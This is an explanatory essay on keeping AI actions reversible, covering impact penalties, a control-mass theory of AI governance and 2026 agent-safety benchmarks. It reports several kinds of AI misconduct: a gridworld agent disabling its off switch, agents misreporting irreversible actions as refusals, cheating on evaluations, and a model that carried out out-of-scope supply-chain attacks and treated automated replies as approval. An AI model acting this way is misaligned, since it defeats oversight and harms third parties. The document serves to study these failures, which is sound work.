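Krakovna and colleagues ran a similar test on a larger grid with the same rewards. They also tried a cruder penalty, based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline state. It failed because either push made an exact return impossible in their grid, so both routes received the maximum penalty. Under such a rule, an agent that has broken one vase receives no further penalty for breaking another ninety-nine.

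### Keeping other goals within reach

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. They expect designers to get the reward wrong, notice the mistake and correct it. The agent should therefore stay able to pursue the corrected goal, which nobody knows yet. Their method, attainable utility preservation, protects the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals, in the hope that this protects the unknown one too:

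Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

New reward = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. The sums run over the extra goals, numbered i. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect from goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. ∅ stands for doing nothing, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Dividing by the scale keeps the result the same whether a goal's rewards are measured in single points or in thousands.

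In the small grid, suppose three extra goals are worth 1 each: getting the box to column 3, getting it to column 4, and standing in the bottom left square. If time doesn't matter, an agent that does nothing could still achieve any of them, so the scale is 3. Pushing the box into the corner makes the first two impossible, so the penalty is 2. With λ at 10, the short route is worth 49 − 10 × 2/3, or about 42.3, so the agent again prefers the long route, which is worth 45.

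The extra goals don't have to be sensible. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, and five were enough in their box-and-corner test. Random goals work because many goals depend on the same things. For example, a robot that wrecks a factory machine can no longer make any of that machine's products, including whichever one the designers turn out to want.

Unlike relative reachability, attainable utility preservation also penalizes gains in ability. Suppose an agent's designers are about to switch it off. If the agent does nothing, it will soon be unable to pursue any goal, so disabling the off switch would greatly increase what it can achieve. A penalty for losses alone wouldn't discourage that. In one test, an agent trained with relative reachability disabled its off switch, while one trained with the full version of attainable utility preservation left it alone. A simpler version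 that didn't look several steps ahead failed the test, because the shutdown came two steps later.

Krakovna and colleagues point out that if an agent loses reward for every change in its abilities, it may avoid useful changes as well as harmful ones. For example, a robot that clears a blocked corridor can reach many more rooms, so it would lose reward for clearing it.

### Choosing a baseline

In the small grid, nothing moves unless the agent moves it. Choosing a baseline becomes difficult in settings where other people also change things.

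| What the agent compares the present with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The world as it was at the start | It stops changes that other people are making |
| The world as it would be if the agent had never acted | It undoes its own good work |
| The world as it would be without the agent's latest action | It ignores effects that come later, unless it looks ahead |

Krakovna and colleagues tested the first baseline in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible. An agent that compared each state with the starting state took the dish off the belt, although this did not help with its own task.

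In the test of the second baseline, a vase sat on the belt and the agent was rewarded for saving it from falling off the end. The agent took the vase off, collected the reward and put it back. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counted as a deviation, and the agent was penalized until it got rid of the vase.

Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids both problems. To catch delayed effects, the agent also has to predict what would follow if it did nothing from then on. But doing nothing is sometimes a bad standard. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' examples, an agent is driving on a winding road and would crash if it stopped steering. The agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have wrecked the car anyway.

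*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) raises a more basic objection, which is that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options. If a strong robot puts a heavy crate in front of someone's door, the person inside can't get out, but the robot receives almost no penalty because it could move the crate at any time and its abilities hardly change. Designers could add goals that concern the person, but the formula would still measure the robot's ability to achieve those goals rather than the person's own ability.

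### From grids to language models

Calculating relative reachability exactly requires comparing every pair of states. The small grid has 28 states and therefore 784 pairs. A ten-by-ten grid with three boxes of different colours has about 94 million states and almost nine quadrillion pairs, and an ordinary office computer has far more possible states.

Attainable utility preservation needs only one set of estimates for each extra goal, but Overman and Bayati (2026) note in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* that these estimates are still hard to compute. They add that there is no principled way to choose λ and that the original method gives no guarantee about how often the agent does harm.

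Their version for language-model agents replaces the extra goals with overseers, which may be smaller models or simple automatic checks. Each overseer scores the action that the agent proposes and a cautious default, such as deferring to a person. The penalty is the sum of the differences between the two scores, again multiplied by λ. After each step the software adjusts λ:

new λ = λ + η × (ℓ − α)

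Here ℓ is the harm just observed, from 0 to 1; α is the rate of harm the operator will accept; and η controls the size of the adjustment. If α is 5% and η is 0.1, then λ rises by 0.095 after a fully harmful action and falls by 0.005 after a harmless one. These changes cancel out when one action in 20 is fully harmful and the rest are harmless. In tests on programming tasks and text-based games, the rate of violations came close to the chosen target, even when the agent was deliberately misaligned and stronger than its overseers.

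This is an improvement for mistakes that people can survive and notice, but it suits irreversible harm much less well. The software becomes more cautious only after it observes a harm, and the guarantee applies to an average over many actions. An operator may accept faulty code one time in 20, but nobody would accept that rate for releasing a virus. The guarantee also requires the cautious default to be safe enough, which it isn't on the winding road.

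*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) keeps more of the original purpose. Nayebi's agent has five objectives in strict order of priority: defer to people, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid closing off options, and do the task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for a serious failure higher on the list. The fourth objective is attainable utility preservation, adapted for an agent that can't see everything. If the agent is 95% sure before an action that a file is recoverable and 60% sure afterwards, that file contributes 0.35 to the penalty, before averaging with the other things the agent is protecting.

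Nayebi proves that such an agent accepts correction in a simplified game, and that its chance of failing over many steps stays bounded if it has learned each objective accurately enough. The original difficulty remains, because a developer would still have to teach a model to recognise lost options in situations nobody has listed. Nayebi also proves that accepting correction and doing good are separate properties in general, since the person giving the corrections may be wrong.

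Most recent work on language-model agents has moved the check outside the model. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) traces the development from relative reachability to current tests and guards. ToolEmu, for example, replaces an agent's real tools with a language model that imitates them, so testers can see a risky deletion without losing any files. *POLAR* blocks a call if its reversibility score is too low. OpenAI (2025) instead uses plain language, and lists controlling side effects among the ways its models can reduce the impact of their errors.

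### Limits on what AI may decide

A safeguard on a single AI agent doesn't stop a company from gradually handing its important decisions to AI. The theoretical preprint *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) therefore applies the idea of preventing irreversible outcomes to whole institutions. Shu and Wei argue that societies stay safe without eliminating every error, by making sure that no single opaque point of failure can trigger irreversible harm, as in the command of nuclear weapons.

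The paper's central quantity is decision-energy density, which is the rate at which a person or system makes decisions, times the average impact of each decision, times its reach, or the number of places where it takes effect. Suppose a shop manager sets 20 prices a day for one shop, and a retail chain's software sets 2,000 a day that each apply in 50 shops. If the average impact is the same, the software's decision-energy density is 5,000 times the manager's.

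| | Decisions a day | Impact of each | Reach | Decision-energy density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 20 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Software | 2,000 | 1 | 50 | 100,000 |

Shu and Wei then multiply this density by the share of decisions that take effect and that no one else can reverse in substance, and call the result control mass. Software that only suggests prices has a control mass of zero. If the software sets prices and staff properly review all but 1% of them, its control mass is 1,000, which is 50 times that of a manager whom nobody reviews. Shu and Wei call whoever or whatever has the largest control mass the "sovereignty node", meaning the effective centre of control.

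Deployment friction is the cost of reliably carrying out a decision divided by the cost of making it. In Shu and Wei's model, the number of decisions grows faster as friction falls. If making a decision costs £1, and the cost of carrying it out drops from £100 to £2, friction falls from 100 to 2 and the number of decisions grows 50 times as fast. But if AI also cuts the cost of making the decision to one penny, friction rises to 200, and the formula predicts slower growth unless computing power or capability rises enough to compensate. This conflicts with the idea that cheap decisions are the reason for concern.

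In the model, decisions also collect in one place because organisations send work to whichever option scores highest on quality divided by cost, plus a bonus for fitting in with everything around it. Before the bonus, an assessor with a quality of 10 at a cost of 5 scores 2, while software with a quality of 8 at a cost of 1 scores 8. The software therefore gets the work despite its lower quality. Colleagues then rearrange their work around it, which raises its bonus and brings it more work.

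Shu and Wei propose three limits on AI systems. The systems must not have authority over irreversible decisions, such as using military force or shutting down critical infrastructure. They must not directly control critical resources, such as weapons, energy systems, large computing clusters or capital accounts. And they must not increase their own abilities, permissions or number of copies faster than a small fixed rate without outside approval.

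### How small risks add up

To explain why a low error rate isn't enough, Shu and Wei use a standard formula from probability:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

P is the chance of at least one irreversible loss, p is the chance that a single action contributes to one, and N is the number of actions. The results below assume that p is one in a million.

| Number of actions (N) | Chance of at least one loss (P) |
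|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |

An agent that is safe 999,999 times out of a million has a 63% chance of causing a loss within a million actions. If engineers make each action ten times safer, that chance falls to 9.5%. Over enough actions, a loss becomes almost certain if the risk per action stays above some fixed minimum.

The formula also assumes that the actions fail independently. The actions of copies of one model don't, because the copies have the same weights and so the same flaws. OpenAI's sycophantic update, for instance, changed the behaviour of a model that many people were using at once. Suppose the million actions come in groups, and the actions in each group either all fail or all succeed.

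| Separate groups | Actions in each group | Chance of at least one loss | Losses when a group fails | Average number of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 million | 0.0001% | 1 million | 1 |

When actions are more closely coupled, the average loss doesn't change, but the losses come in fewer and far larger events. Shu and Wei write that risk grows with both the number of actions and how closely they are coupled. Yet if p stays the same, closer coupling makes P smaller, so P is a poor measure of the danger.

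For irreversible harm, the size of an event often matters more than whether one occurs. If one branch of a bank loses its customer records, staff can rebuild many of them from other branches and from the customers' own statements. If every branch loses its records on the same day, staff have much less to rebuild from, and the loss can become permanent. A regulator who looked only at P, the chance of a loss, would see identical copies as an improvement because they cut it from 63% to almost nothing.

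### What the theorem proves

Shu and Wei's main result, a "boundary stabilization theorem", is that if the three limits always hold, the control mass of every AI system stays below a fixed ceiling that is lower than the control mass of the most powerful human institution. People would then keep control without having to prove that AI is always right.

In the proof, each limit caps one part of the product. Barring irreversible decisions caps an AI system's impact, denying it critical resources caps its reach, and preventing self-expansion keeps both from growing uncontrollably. But the proof establishes this only "in sovereignty-relevant subspaces", meaning the areas the limits already cover.

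In those areas, the conclusion adds little to the assumption. If AI has no authority over irreversible decisions, it has no control over them, and anyone with any authority has more control.

The conclusion doesn't follow if control mass is counted over all decisions. The retail chain's software stays within all three limits, because staff can change a price back, prices aren't a critical resource and the software doesn't expand itself. No one reviews its prices, so it has a control mass of 100,000, compared with the manager's 20. The chain could add another 5,000 shops without breaking any limit. The software would be the centre of control by Shu and Wei's definition.

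They could answer that a real transfer of sovereignty requires more than this. In another proposition, they state that control has passed to an AI system if it has the largest control mass *and* some authority in one of the three restricted areas, but they don't state that both conditions are necessary. Treating them as necessary would rescue the theorem, but it would then mean little more than that people keep control of whatever AI is forbidden to control. It would also leave out a good deal of power. Software that ranks the news, screens job applicants and sets rents might make only reversible decisions and still shape a country more than its parliament does, which is one way gradual disempowerment could happen.

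The third limit restricts how fast an AI system can expand, but not how far. A system that may add one unit of authority a month could add 120 in ten years. Its authority has no fixed ceiling unless the permitted rate is zero or someone also sets a maximum.

Shu and Wei claim only that their theorem shows how a system can stay governable, not that AI becomes harmless. The limits are sensible as a design rule. A bank can withhold the password to its main accounts from an agent without understanding how the agent works. The theorem adds little to the case for doing so.

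### Who decides what is irreversible

Defining AI safety as the prevention of irreversible outcomes requires a way to tell which decisions are irreversible. Shu and Wei define a decision as irreversible if its expected cost of reversal is large, whether physical, strategic, legal, financial or political. They give no figure for "large" and don't say who should judge. Under their definition, selling £100 of shares is clearly reversible and selling £10 billion in an afternoon is clearly irreversible, but a bank couldn't tell how to classify a £10 million sale. If the bank makes that judgement itself, it has an incentive to call the sale reversible, because doing so saves the cost of a human review.

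Even people without that incentive disagree about which actions are reversible. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 software tools for AI agents into five classes, from tools that only read data to tools whose effects nobody can undo. Their ratings differed from the tool makers' labels for 118 of the 481 tools where they could match the two, or about a quarter.

Sufi also reviewed a sample of 150 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system proposed. He rated 148 of them, and 75 of his ratings matched the pair's draft. Of the other 73 ratings, 67 were more severe than the draft. By default, the pair's software requires a person's approval for anything in the top three classes. That would cover 85 of the 150 tools under the draft ratings and 117 of the 148 under Sufi's. The ratings differed partly because they were based on different assumptions, such as whether an outsider might have seen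 the change and who could reverse it. A law that used only the word "irreversible" would leave the same questions open.

Leaving the judgement to the agent looks worse. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents hold back when they should, describes agents that carry out an irreversible action and then claim to have refused. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, none of the trained models learned to ask which contact a user meant when the instruction was ambiguous.

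A cautious default helps with the gaps. Waghmare and Sufi's software puts any call it doesn't recognise in the most severe class, so a missing entry causes a delay rather than data loss. Developers can also shorten the list by changing the tools. *Revisable by Design* argues that an action becomes easier to undo with a better tool, such as one with a command to reverse it, but not with a better model. If 90% of a task's actions are easy to undo, a task with 50 actions will contain about five that aren't, however capable the agent is.

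### Reversible steps that add up

A list of irreversible decisions also misses harm that comes from a series of decisions that each look harmless. Software can check for such a series within a single task. Once an agent has read any data, Waghmare and Sufi's guard treats every later call that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list.

The guard was applied to recordings of earlier tests, including 29 runs in which an attacker had tricked the agent and the harmful action could be identified. It would have asked for approval before all 29 harmful actions, while a simpler rule that asks before any change to data would have caught 18. The guard would have caught the other 11 because it treats visiting a web page as a way of leaking data. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the guard would have asked 1,904 times, nine more than the simpler rule. All the recordings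 came from one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nobody knows whether a person would have refused the 29 requests.

No comparable guard exists for institutions, which change over years. Shu and Wei describe how a company might first let AI recommend actions, then let it carry out the low-risk ones, use more tools, handle exceptions and finally obtain its own credentials. Each step saves money and looks reasonable. Their theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that the limits always hold, and in this example they gradually fail.

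Suppose a bank employs 100 people to review its AI system's loan decisions and cuts their number by a tenth every quarter. After three years it has about 28. A regulator who objected only to cuts of more than a tenth would have allowed every cut. A rule requiring at least 60 reviewers would have stopped the fifth.

The regulator faces the problem of choosing a baseline. As with the marginal risk of new models, comparing each step only with the last one hides the total change. Comparing with a fixed starting date shows the total but can also block good changes, as when the agent in the sushi restaurant kept the customer from eating. If the AI system has become so reliable that 30 reviewers are enough, the bank should be able to show this and have the minimum lowered. Anyone who wants to remove reviewers would then have to prove that they aren't needed before removing them.

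### Replies and missing measurements

Shu and Wei answer several objections, including that "energy" is only a metaphor. They reply that they don't mean a physical quantity, and that economists find "market power" useful even though it has no physical basis. But economists can estimate market power from prices and costs, whereas nobody has proposed a unit for the impact of a decision that would let a regulator compare a refused loan with a cancelled operation.

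Another objection is that AI can't be in control while it depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. Shu and Wei reply that large bureaucracies and financial networks also depend on people, yet produce results that no individual controls. This is a good answer, because the staff who keep a system running can stop it only if they can act together and manage without it afterwards.

They also deny treating AI as the only dangerous technology. They consider AI unusual because its ability to make decisions is rising while the cost of deploying it falls sharply. Firms have been slow to adopt AI, which suggests that obstacles outside the software are still considerable.

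The paper describes its lack of evidence as its most important limitation. It contains no data, and none of its quantities has a measured value. One proposition states that tracing an action to a responsible person becomes harder as AI makes more decisions, but the proof assumes that the two are inversely related. Computers can also make tracing easier. Hugging Face used a log to reconstruct what OpenAI's agents had done, although a log doesn't establish who is responsible for those actions.

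Shu and Wei suggest case studies in finance, software operations and the military to find the point at which human oversight becomes a formality. They propose measuring, among other things, how often people overrule the AI. A 1% rate could mean that the system is excellent or that reviewers have stopped checking its decisions. An organisation could tell the difference by adding known mistakes to the review queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

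## How this compares with correct outputs and preference alignment

Developers work on output-level correctness to make an AI system's answers right, and on preference alignment to make its aims good. Keeping outcomes reversible does neither. A reviewer can reach opposite verdicts on the same event depending on which approach she uses, partly because each covers a different period.

| | Output-level correctness | Preference alignment | Preventing irreversible outcomes |
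|---|---|---|---|
| What a reviewer measures | Whether an answer or action is accurate and permitted | How closely a model's behaviour matches what people want | Whether people could restore the earlier state, and how soon |
| Over what period | One answer or task, usually minutes | The conversations that raters and testers see | From before the action until it is too late to recover, sometimes years |
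| Who sets the standard | Whoever writes the answer key or the rules | The developer, who chooses the raters and principles | Whoever decides what must stay recoverable, such as a regulator or the system's operator |
| What counts as failure | A wrong or forbidden output | Behaviour that people would reject if they understood it | A loss that nobody can undo in time |

Two reviewers with the same answer key will nearly always grade an arithmetic problem the same way. No answer key exists for what people want, so developers estimate it from samples. Reviewers don't easily agree on what is irreversible either, as Waghmare and Sufi found when they rated software tools.

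### How developers train on preferences

Training on human comparisons starts with pairs of answers. A person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. From many such choices, the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts what people will pick. If answers A and B have scores a and b, the usual formula is

chance that a person prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

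The chance is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A's score is 1 higher, and 95% if it is 3 higher. The developer then has the chatbot write new answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot from changing too much from its original version, since it might otherwise learn to write strange text that scores well but that people don't like.

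Written principles can replace many of the human choices. The developer writes, for example, that the model should not help people commit violence. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers using the principles, and the developer trains it on the rewritten versions. A model, instead of a person, then picks the better of two answers, and training continues as before. This is cheaper, and outsiders can read the principles if the developer publishes them. But someone at the company still has to choose the principles, and the model still has to interpret them.

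With either method, whoever compares the answers usually doesn't see what happens after someone acts on them. Users' ratings helped produce the sycophantic GPT-4o that OpenAI rolled back. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) lists other problems with preferences as a standard: people want things they regret the next day, or want things because of false information, and some want to hurt others.

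People also like clever answers, so a model can become more popular just by becoming more capable. Ren and colleagues tested this on 26 chat models. They combined a dozen capability benchmarks into one score per model and compared it with two popular measures of human preference. A correlation of 100% would mean that both put the models in the same order. The correlations were 78.7% for one measure and 62.1% for the other, while the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A developer could therefore raise a model's preference score by training a bigger model and present the increase as a safety improvement.

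The models tested were from 2024, and both measures mostly reward helpfulness in conversation. The result is good reason to distrust those scores as evidence of safety, but it doesn't show that preference training makes models no safer.

### Five cases

In this table, a system passes if a reviewer using only that approach would find no fault with it.

| Case | Output-level correctness | Preference alignment | Preventing irreversible outcomes |
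|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives a wrong answer, and a person corrects it the next day | Fail | Probably a pass, since the model was trying to help | Pass, if nobody acted on the answer overnight |
| An agent obeys an order to delete the only copy of an archive | Pass | Unclear, since the person who gave the order may not have known it was the only copy | Fail, if anyone needed the archive |
| A developer publishes the weights of a well-behaved model, and other people alter them | Pass for the original | Pass for the original | Fail at publication, if an altered copy could do lasting harm |
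| A bank's system discriminates in refusing loans, and the bank later reverses the refusals | Fail, but only if the reviewer compares groups | Depends on whose preferences the developer used | Pass, apart from any lasting losses in the meantime |
| A firm gets useful advice for years and can no longer work without it | Pass every time | Pass | Fail, if anyone checks |

For the first case, suppose a clinic's chatbot tells a patient on Monday that she can eat before Thursday's blood test, and a nurse corrects it on Tuesday. Nobody is worse off, and only the correctness check would record the error. The clinic should still want to know about it, because a chatbot that is often wrong will eventually mislead somebody at a worse moment. If the patient had asked how many tablets to take that night, the nurse's correction could have come too late, and a similar mistake would have failed the third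 test as well.

In the second case, a manager short of disk space tells an agent to delete a folder of old projects. The agent has permission and deletes the right folder, so a reviewer who checks only the action finds nothing wrong. The manager's order is evidence of what she wants, but weak evidence if she believed there was a backup. A well-trained agent might ask her, or it might have learned from its raters that users find questions annoying. Software that held the folder for 30 days would protect her whether or not the agent asked. But people who ask a company to erase their records need permanent deletion, and a rule that counted every irreversible action as a failure would wrongly include those deletions.

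An altered model is harder to assess. Correctness and alignment tests apply to the weights that the developer published, and they can't cover versions that nobody has made yet. Measures taken earlier in training may not last either. In October 2026, AISI assessed open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered the training data. It found the filtering effective and selective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning", meaning further training. A developer who asks what can be undone will notice before publication that the release can't be, but this is equally true of harmless models. To decide whether the release is dangerous, the developer has to estimate what an altered copy could do and whether anyone could repair the harm. Much of that estimate comes from capability tests with right and wrong answers.

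In the loan example, suppose 1,000 people from each of two ethnic groups apply, with the same spread of incomes and repayment records. The system approves 600 from the first group and 450 from the second. Every refused applicant gets a letter with a true reason, such as a short credit history. A reviewer who reads the 950 letters one at a time could pass them all, and would see the 150-loan gap only by comparing the groups. Preference training helps only if the right people do the rating. The bank's managers may be happy with the system, and the applicants were probably not among the raters.

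Ordinary testing is least likely to catch the last case. An accounting firm gets correct advice every day, its staff like the system, and after four years none of them can prepare a difficult tax return alone. A guard that checks each action for reversibility would also miss this loss of skill, because no single piece of advice was irreversible. The firm would have to look for the problem deliberately, for instance by working without the system for one day every quarter.

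Preference alignment doesn't reliably catch any of these cases. This understates its value, because its main potential benefit is in situations nobody has anticipated, which a table can't list.

### Good answers and real outcomes

Even perfect marking of a model's answers doesn't measure their effect, which depends on what people can do with them. By 2025, leading models were beating experts on written biology tests that included planning and troubleshooting laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models helped beginners in a real laboratory.

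Researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly split them into two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. Everyone worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The main question was how many would complete three core tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence.

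Four people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore consistent with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Nine successes in total were too few for a precise estimate.

They then pooled the results of all five tasks in the study, including a basic skills test and a measurement task. This analysis suggests that AI makes success on a typical task like these about 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers had not planned the analysis before the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison. The interval also includes the possibility of no benefit. The AI group did tend to get further, with a higher completion rate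 at 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

The gap between written tests and laboratory results came partly from hands-on skill, which a chatbot can't supply. But the models also gave some wrong answers, especially about genetic sequences and materials for the cloning task. So the trial doesn't show how novices would do with consistently correct advice, and its findings may not apply to later models. It does show that a high score on a biology benchmark was a poor guide to what novices could achieve with these models.

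In that case a test score made the danger look larger than the trial could confirm, whereas an average made GPT-6 Astra look safer than it was in one important setting. OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and reports that it received roughly half as many flags for more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI also found it significantly less likely to take destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions, in web browsing and office work.

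AISI tested Astra on security work before its public release and published the results in September 2026. The tests ran in a simulation, with the classifiers that normally block hacking switched off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the test's scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Such an attack reaches its victims through software they rely on. When AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope explicitly to the listed local parts of the environment, Astra still occasionally completed these attacks.

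Both sets of results can be right, because they come from different work. Suppose one task in a thousand is a security test. A model's rate of serious misbehaviour falls from 0.2% to 0.1% on ordinary tasks but rises from 6.3% to 29.2% on the security tests. Its overall rate falls from about 0.21% to 0.13%. A company that looked only at the overall rate would report an improvement, although the model had become far more likely to attack somebody's software. (Apart from the two AISI percentages, these figures are invented.)

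AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have noticed signs of the simulation and behaved differently because of them. AISI's result therefore can't show how often Astra would attempt these attacks outside a simulation. OpenAI acknowledges a similar limit on its own alignment tests. Based on the transcripts and earlier incidents, AISI thinks Astra might attempt such attacks, though OpenAI's standard safeguards are meant to block them.

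### Benchmarks that count the damage separately

Many tests score agents only on whether they complete the task, a practice Ding and colleagues criticized. Several benchmarks from 2026 separately assess whether agents take harmful or irreversible actions.

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) deals with agents that an attacker has tricked. It compares an agent that saves the attacker's note in a private file with one that gives an outsider lasting access to a sensitive document. An ordinary benchmark records both as "attack succeeded". The paper instead grades how severe the agent's action was, with a separate level for actions that escalate over several steps.

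*AgentAbstain* has 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair has one version in which the agent should act and another in which a single change, such as a missing detail or a contradiction in the records, makes acting wrong. An agent gets credit only if it handles both versions correctly, so always refusing scores zero and acting at random scores at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. In one typical failure, a customer asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. The agent cancels the flight, then discovers that no suitable seat exists and tells the customer, who is left without a flight.

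Newer models may do better, but *AgentAbstain* found that a model's ability to refrain from acting when it should was largely independent of its skill at tasks, so general progress may not be enough. About half of the paper's tasks are only requests for information, so the headline score covers more than irreversible actions.

An agent can also act carelessly and then write a careful final message. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents on requests that could refer to more than one record. In one version of the test, the model Qwen3.5-27B often went ahead with a cancellation despite the ambiguity. In 63% of those runs, its final message mentioned the other matching record, but only after the cancellation had gone through. A rater who read only that message might have praised the model's honesty.

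The most detailed of these benchmarks, *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026), measures what agents do after a mistake. It contains 129 errors that agents made in simulated customer service, personal apps and other software. In one, an agent switched on roaming for the wrong phone line and received a message confirming success. The benchmark restores each situation just after the error and has other agents continue from there. Some get no help, some are told that there was an error, some are also told where it was, and some get a plan for dealing with it.

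| Help given | Runs in which the agent corrected the error | Runs with a complete recovery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% |
| A notice that there was an error | 2% | 2% |
| The location of the error | 2% | 2% |
| A repair plan | 11% | 5% |

A complete recovery required the agent to correct the error, finish the task and damage nothing else it was supposed to protect. In customer service, it also had to follow the company's policy and tell the customer about the mistake. The measure therefore draws on all three approaches. The best of the 12 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, recovered completely in 16% of runs without help and 27% with a plan.

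These averages include 15 errors that nobody could have fixed and 57 for which Dokme and colleagues found neither a fix nor proof that none existed. They demonstrated a fix for each of the remaining 57 before testing any model. On the fixable errors in customer service and one of the two other settings, the best model recovered completely in 54% of runs when given a plan. That is much better, but somebody has to notice the error and write the plan.

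Finishing the task was a poor sign that an agent had recovered from an error. In the simulated personal apps, agents completed the task in 84 runs, all of which an ordinary benchmark would have counted as successes. In 40 of those runs, they left the original error in place, and some of these errors were duplicate payments.

Dokme and colleagues also traced 30 errors step by step to find out when each became too late to fix. In the nine cases where they could identify that moment, it was the mistaken action itself. Another 14 errors were still fixable when the task ended. Teaching agents to recover could help with those 14, but for the nine, somebody would have had to stop the agent before it acted.

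These tests were all simulations with errors that the researchers had selected, so they can't show how often agents make mistakes at work. The personal-apps test included only open-weight models, and a stronger hosted model might have left fewer duplicate payments. However, *Lost in Recovery* (2026) similarly found that agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard lack both the tendency and the ability to recover on their own.

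### The case for each approach

Correctness is quick and cheap to test. At the earlier illustrative price of one cent per call, a bank could run 10,000 old applications through a new system for $100, compare the results with an answer key by morning, and repeat the test after every update. Finding out whether its staff could still manage without the system might take a year. Most everyday complaints about AI are also about incorrect outputs. A customer who gets the wrong delivery date, for example, mainly wants the right one.

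Correct outputs can hide the fact that a system reached them in the wrong way. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability. If a reviewer checks only the final result, a model that cheats can score as well as one that does the work, and the difference may appear only when someone relies on the model.

Preference alignment could cover situations that no list of rules foresaw. Suppose a shop forbids its agent to email customers' personal data, and a caller asks the agent to read out somebody else's address over the phone. No rule mentions phone calls. An agent that follows only the rules might comply, while one that has learned why people care about privacy would refuse. The arguments that Ren and colleagues collected include an old worry that a machine pursuing its specified goal too literally may push everything else to an extreme, including something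 its designers care about. Nobody can close every such gap in advance.

It is uncertain how far this learning extends in practice. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews the SafePro test, which gives agents 275 professional tasks from 51 occupations. Most models behaved unsafely in around half of cases or more, although they could identify what was unsafe. Extra safety instructions reduced the rate by only 5–10%. A model can therefore give the answer about privacy its raters wanted and still read out the address when working as an agent.

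Limits on irreversible outcomes offer some protection even when an AI system makes mistakes or has bad aims. A bank, for example, can withhold its main password from an agent. Such limits also require less agreement about values, because people who want a system to behave in quite different ways may still all want to be able to change it later. However, the limits slow work and lead to more requests for approval. They also don't ensure that the system is useful, since one that did nothing would satisfy them.

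### Where they depend on one another

A limit on irreversible actions works only if somebody recognises those actions. When Waghmare and Sufi used an AI system to help review their ratings, it overlooked a browser tool's option for naming an output file and recommended classing the tool as one that changes nothing. The pair's experiments also showed a problem with Git, which programmers use to keep earlier versions of their code. The documented way of undoing a saved change did not restore everything if the programmer had been in the middle of combining two versions. Correctness testing is good at finding factual errors like these.

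Small error rates matter here. The agent in the earlier example took eight irreversible actions a day. If the software that classifies its actions misses one irreversible action in 20, about every two and a half days the agent will take an irreversible action that no person has approved.

A system that resists its limits can keep looking for a gap in a safeguard, whereas one that makes an unintended error runs into the safeguard more or less by chance. If a safeguard stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an agent that tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. OpenAI's agents found such a gap before they broke into Hugging Face.

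An agent may also follow a safeguard's procedure while defeating its purpose. According to Help Net Security, Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. This was some improvement on the two older models, which never asked, but an approval step protects nobody if the agent accepts a meaningless reply. The software could block the action until a person confirms it, which would work if the agent chose to wait or couldn't bypass the block. AISI warns that isolation and monitoring may become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee, so strict limits can't replace alignment indefinitely.

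Preference alignment depends in turn on correct outputs and reversibility. An aligned agent can still do damage if it has the facts wrong. Developers discover many of their mistakes about what people want only after release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. They can correct those mistakes in a hosted model if the first version did nothing irreparable.

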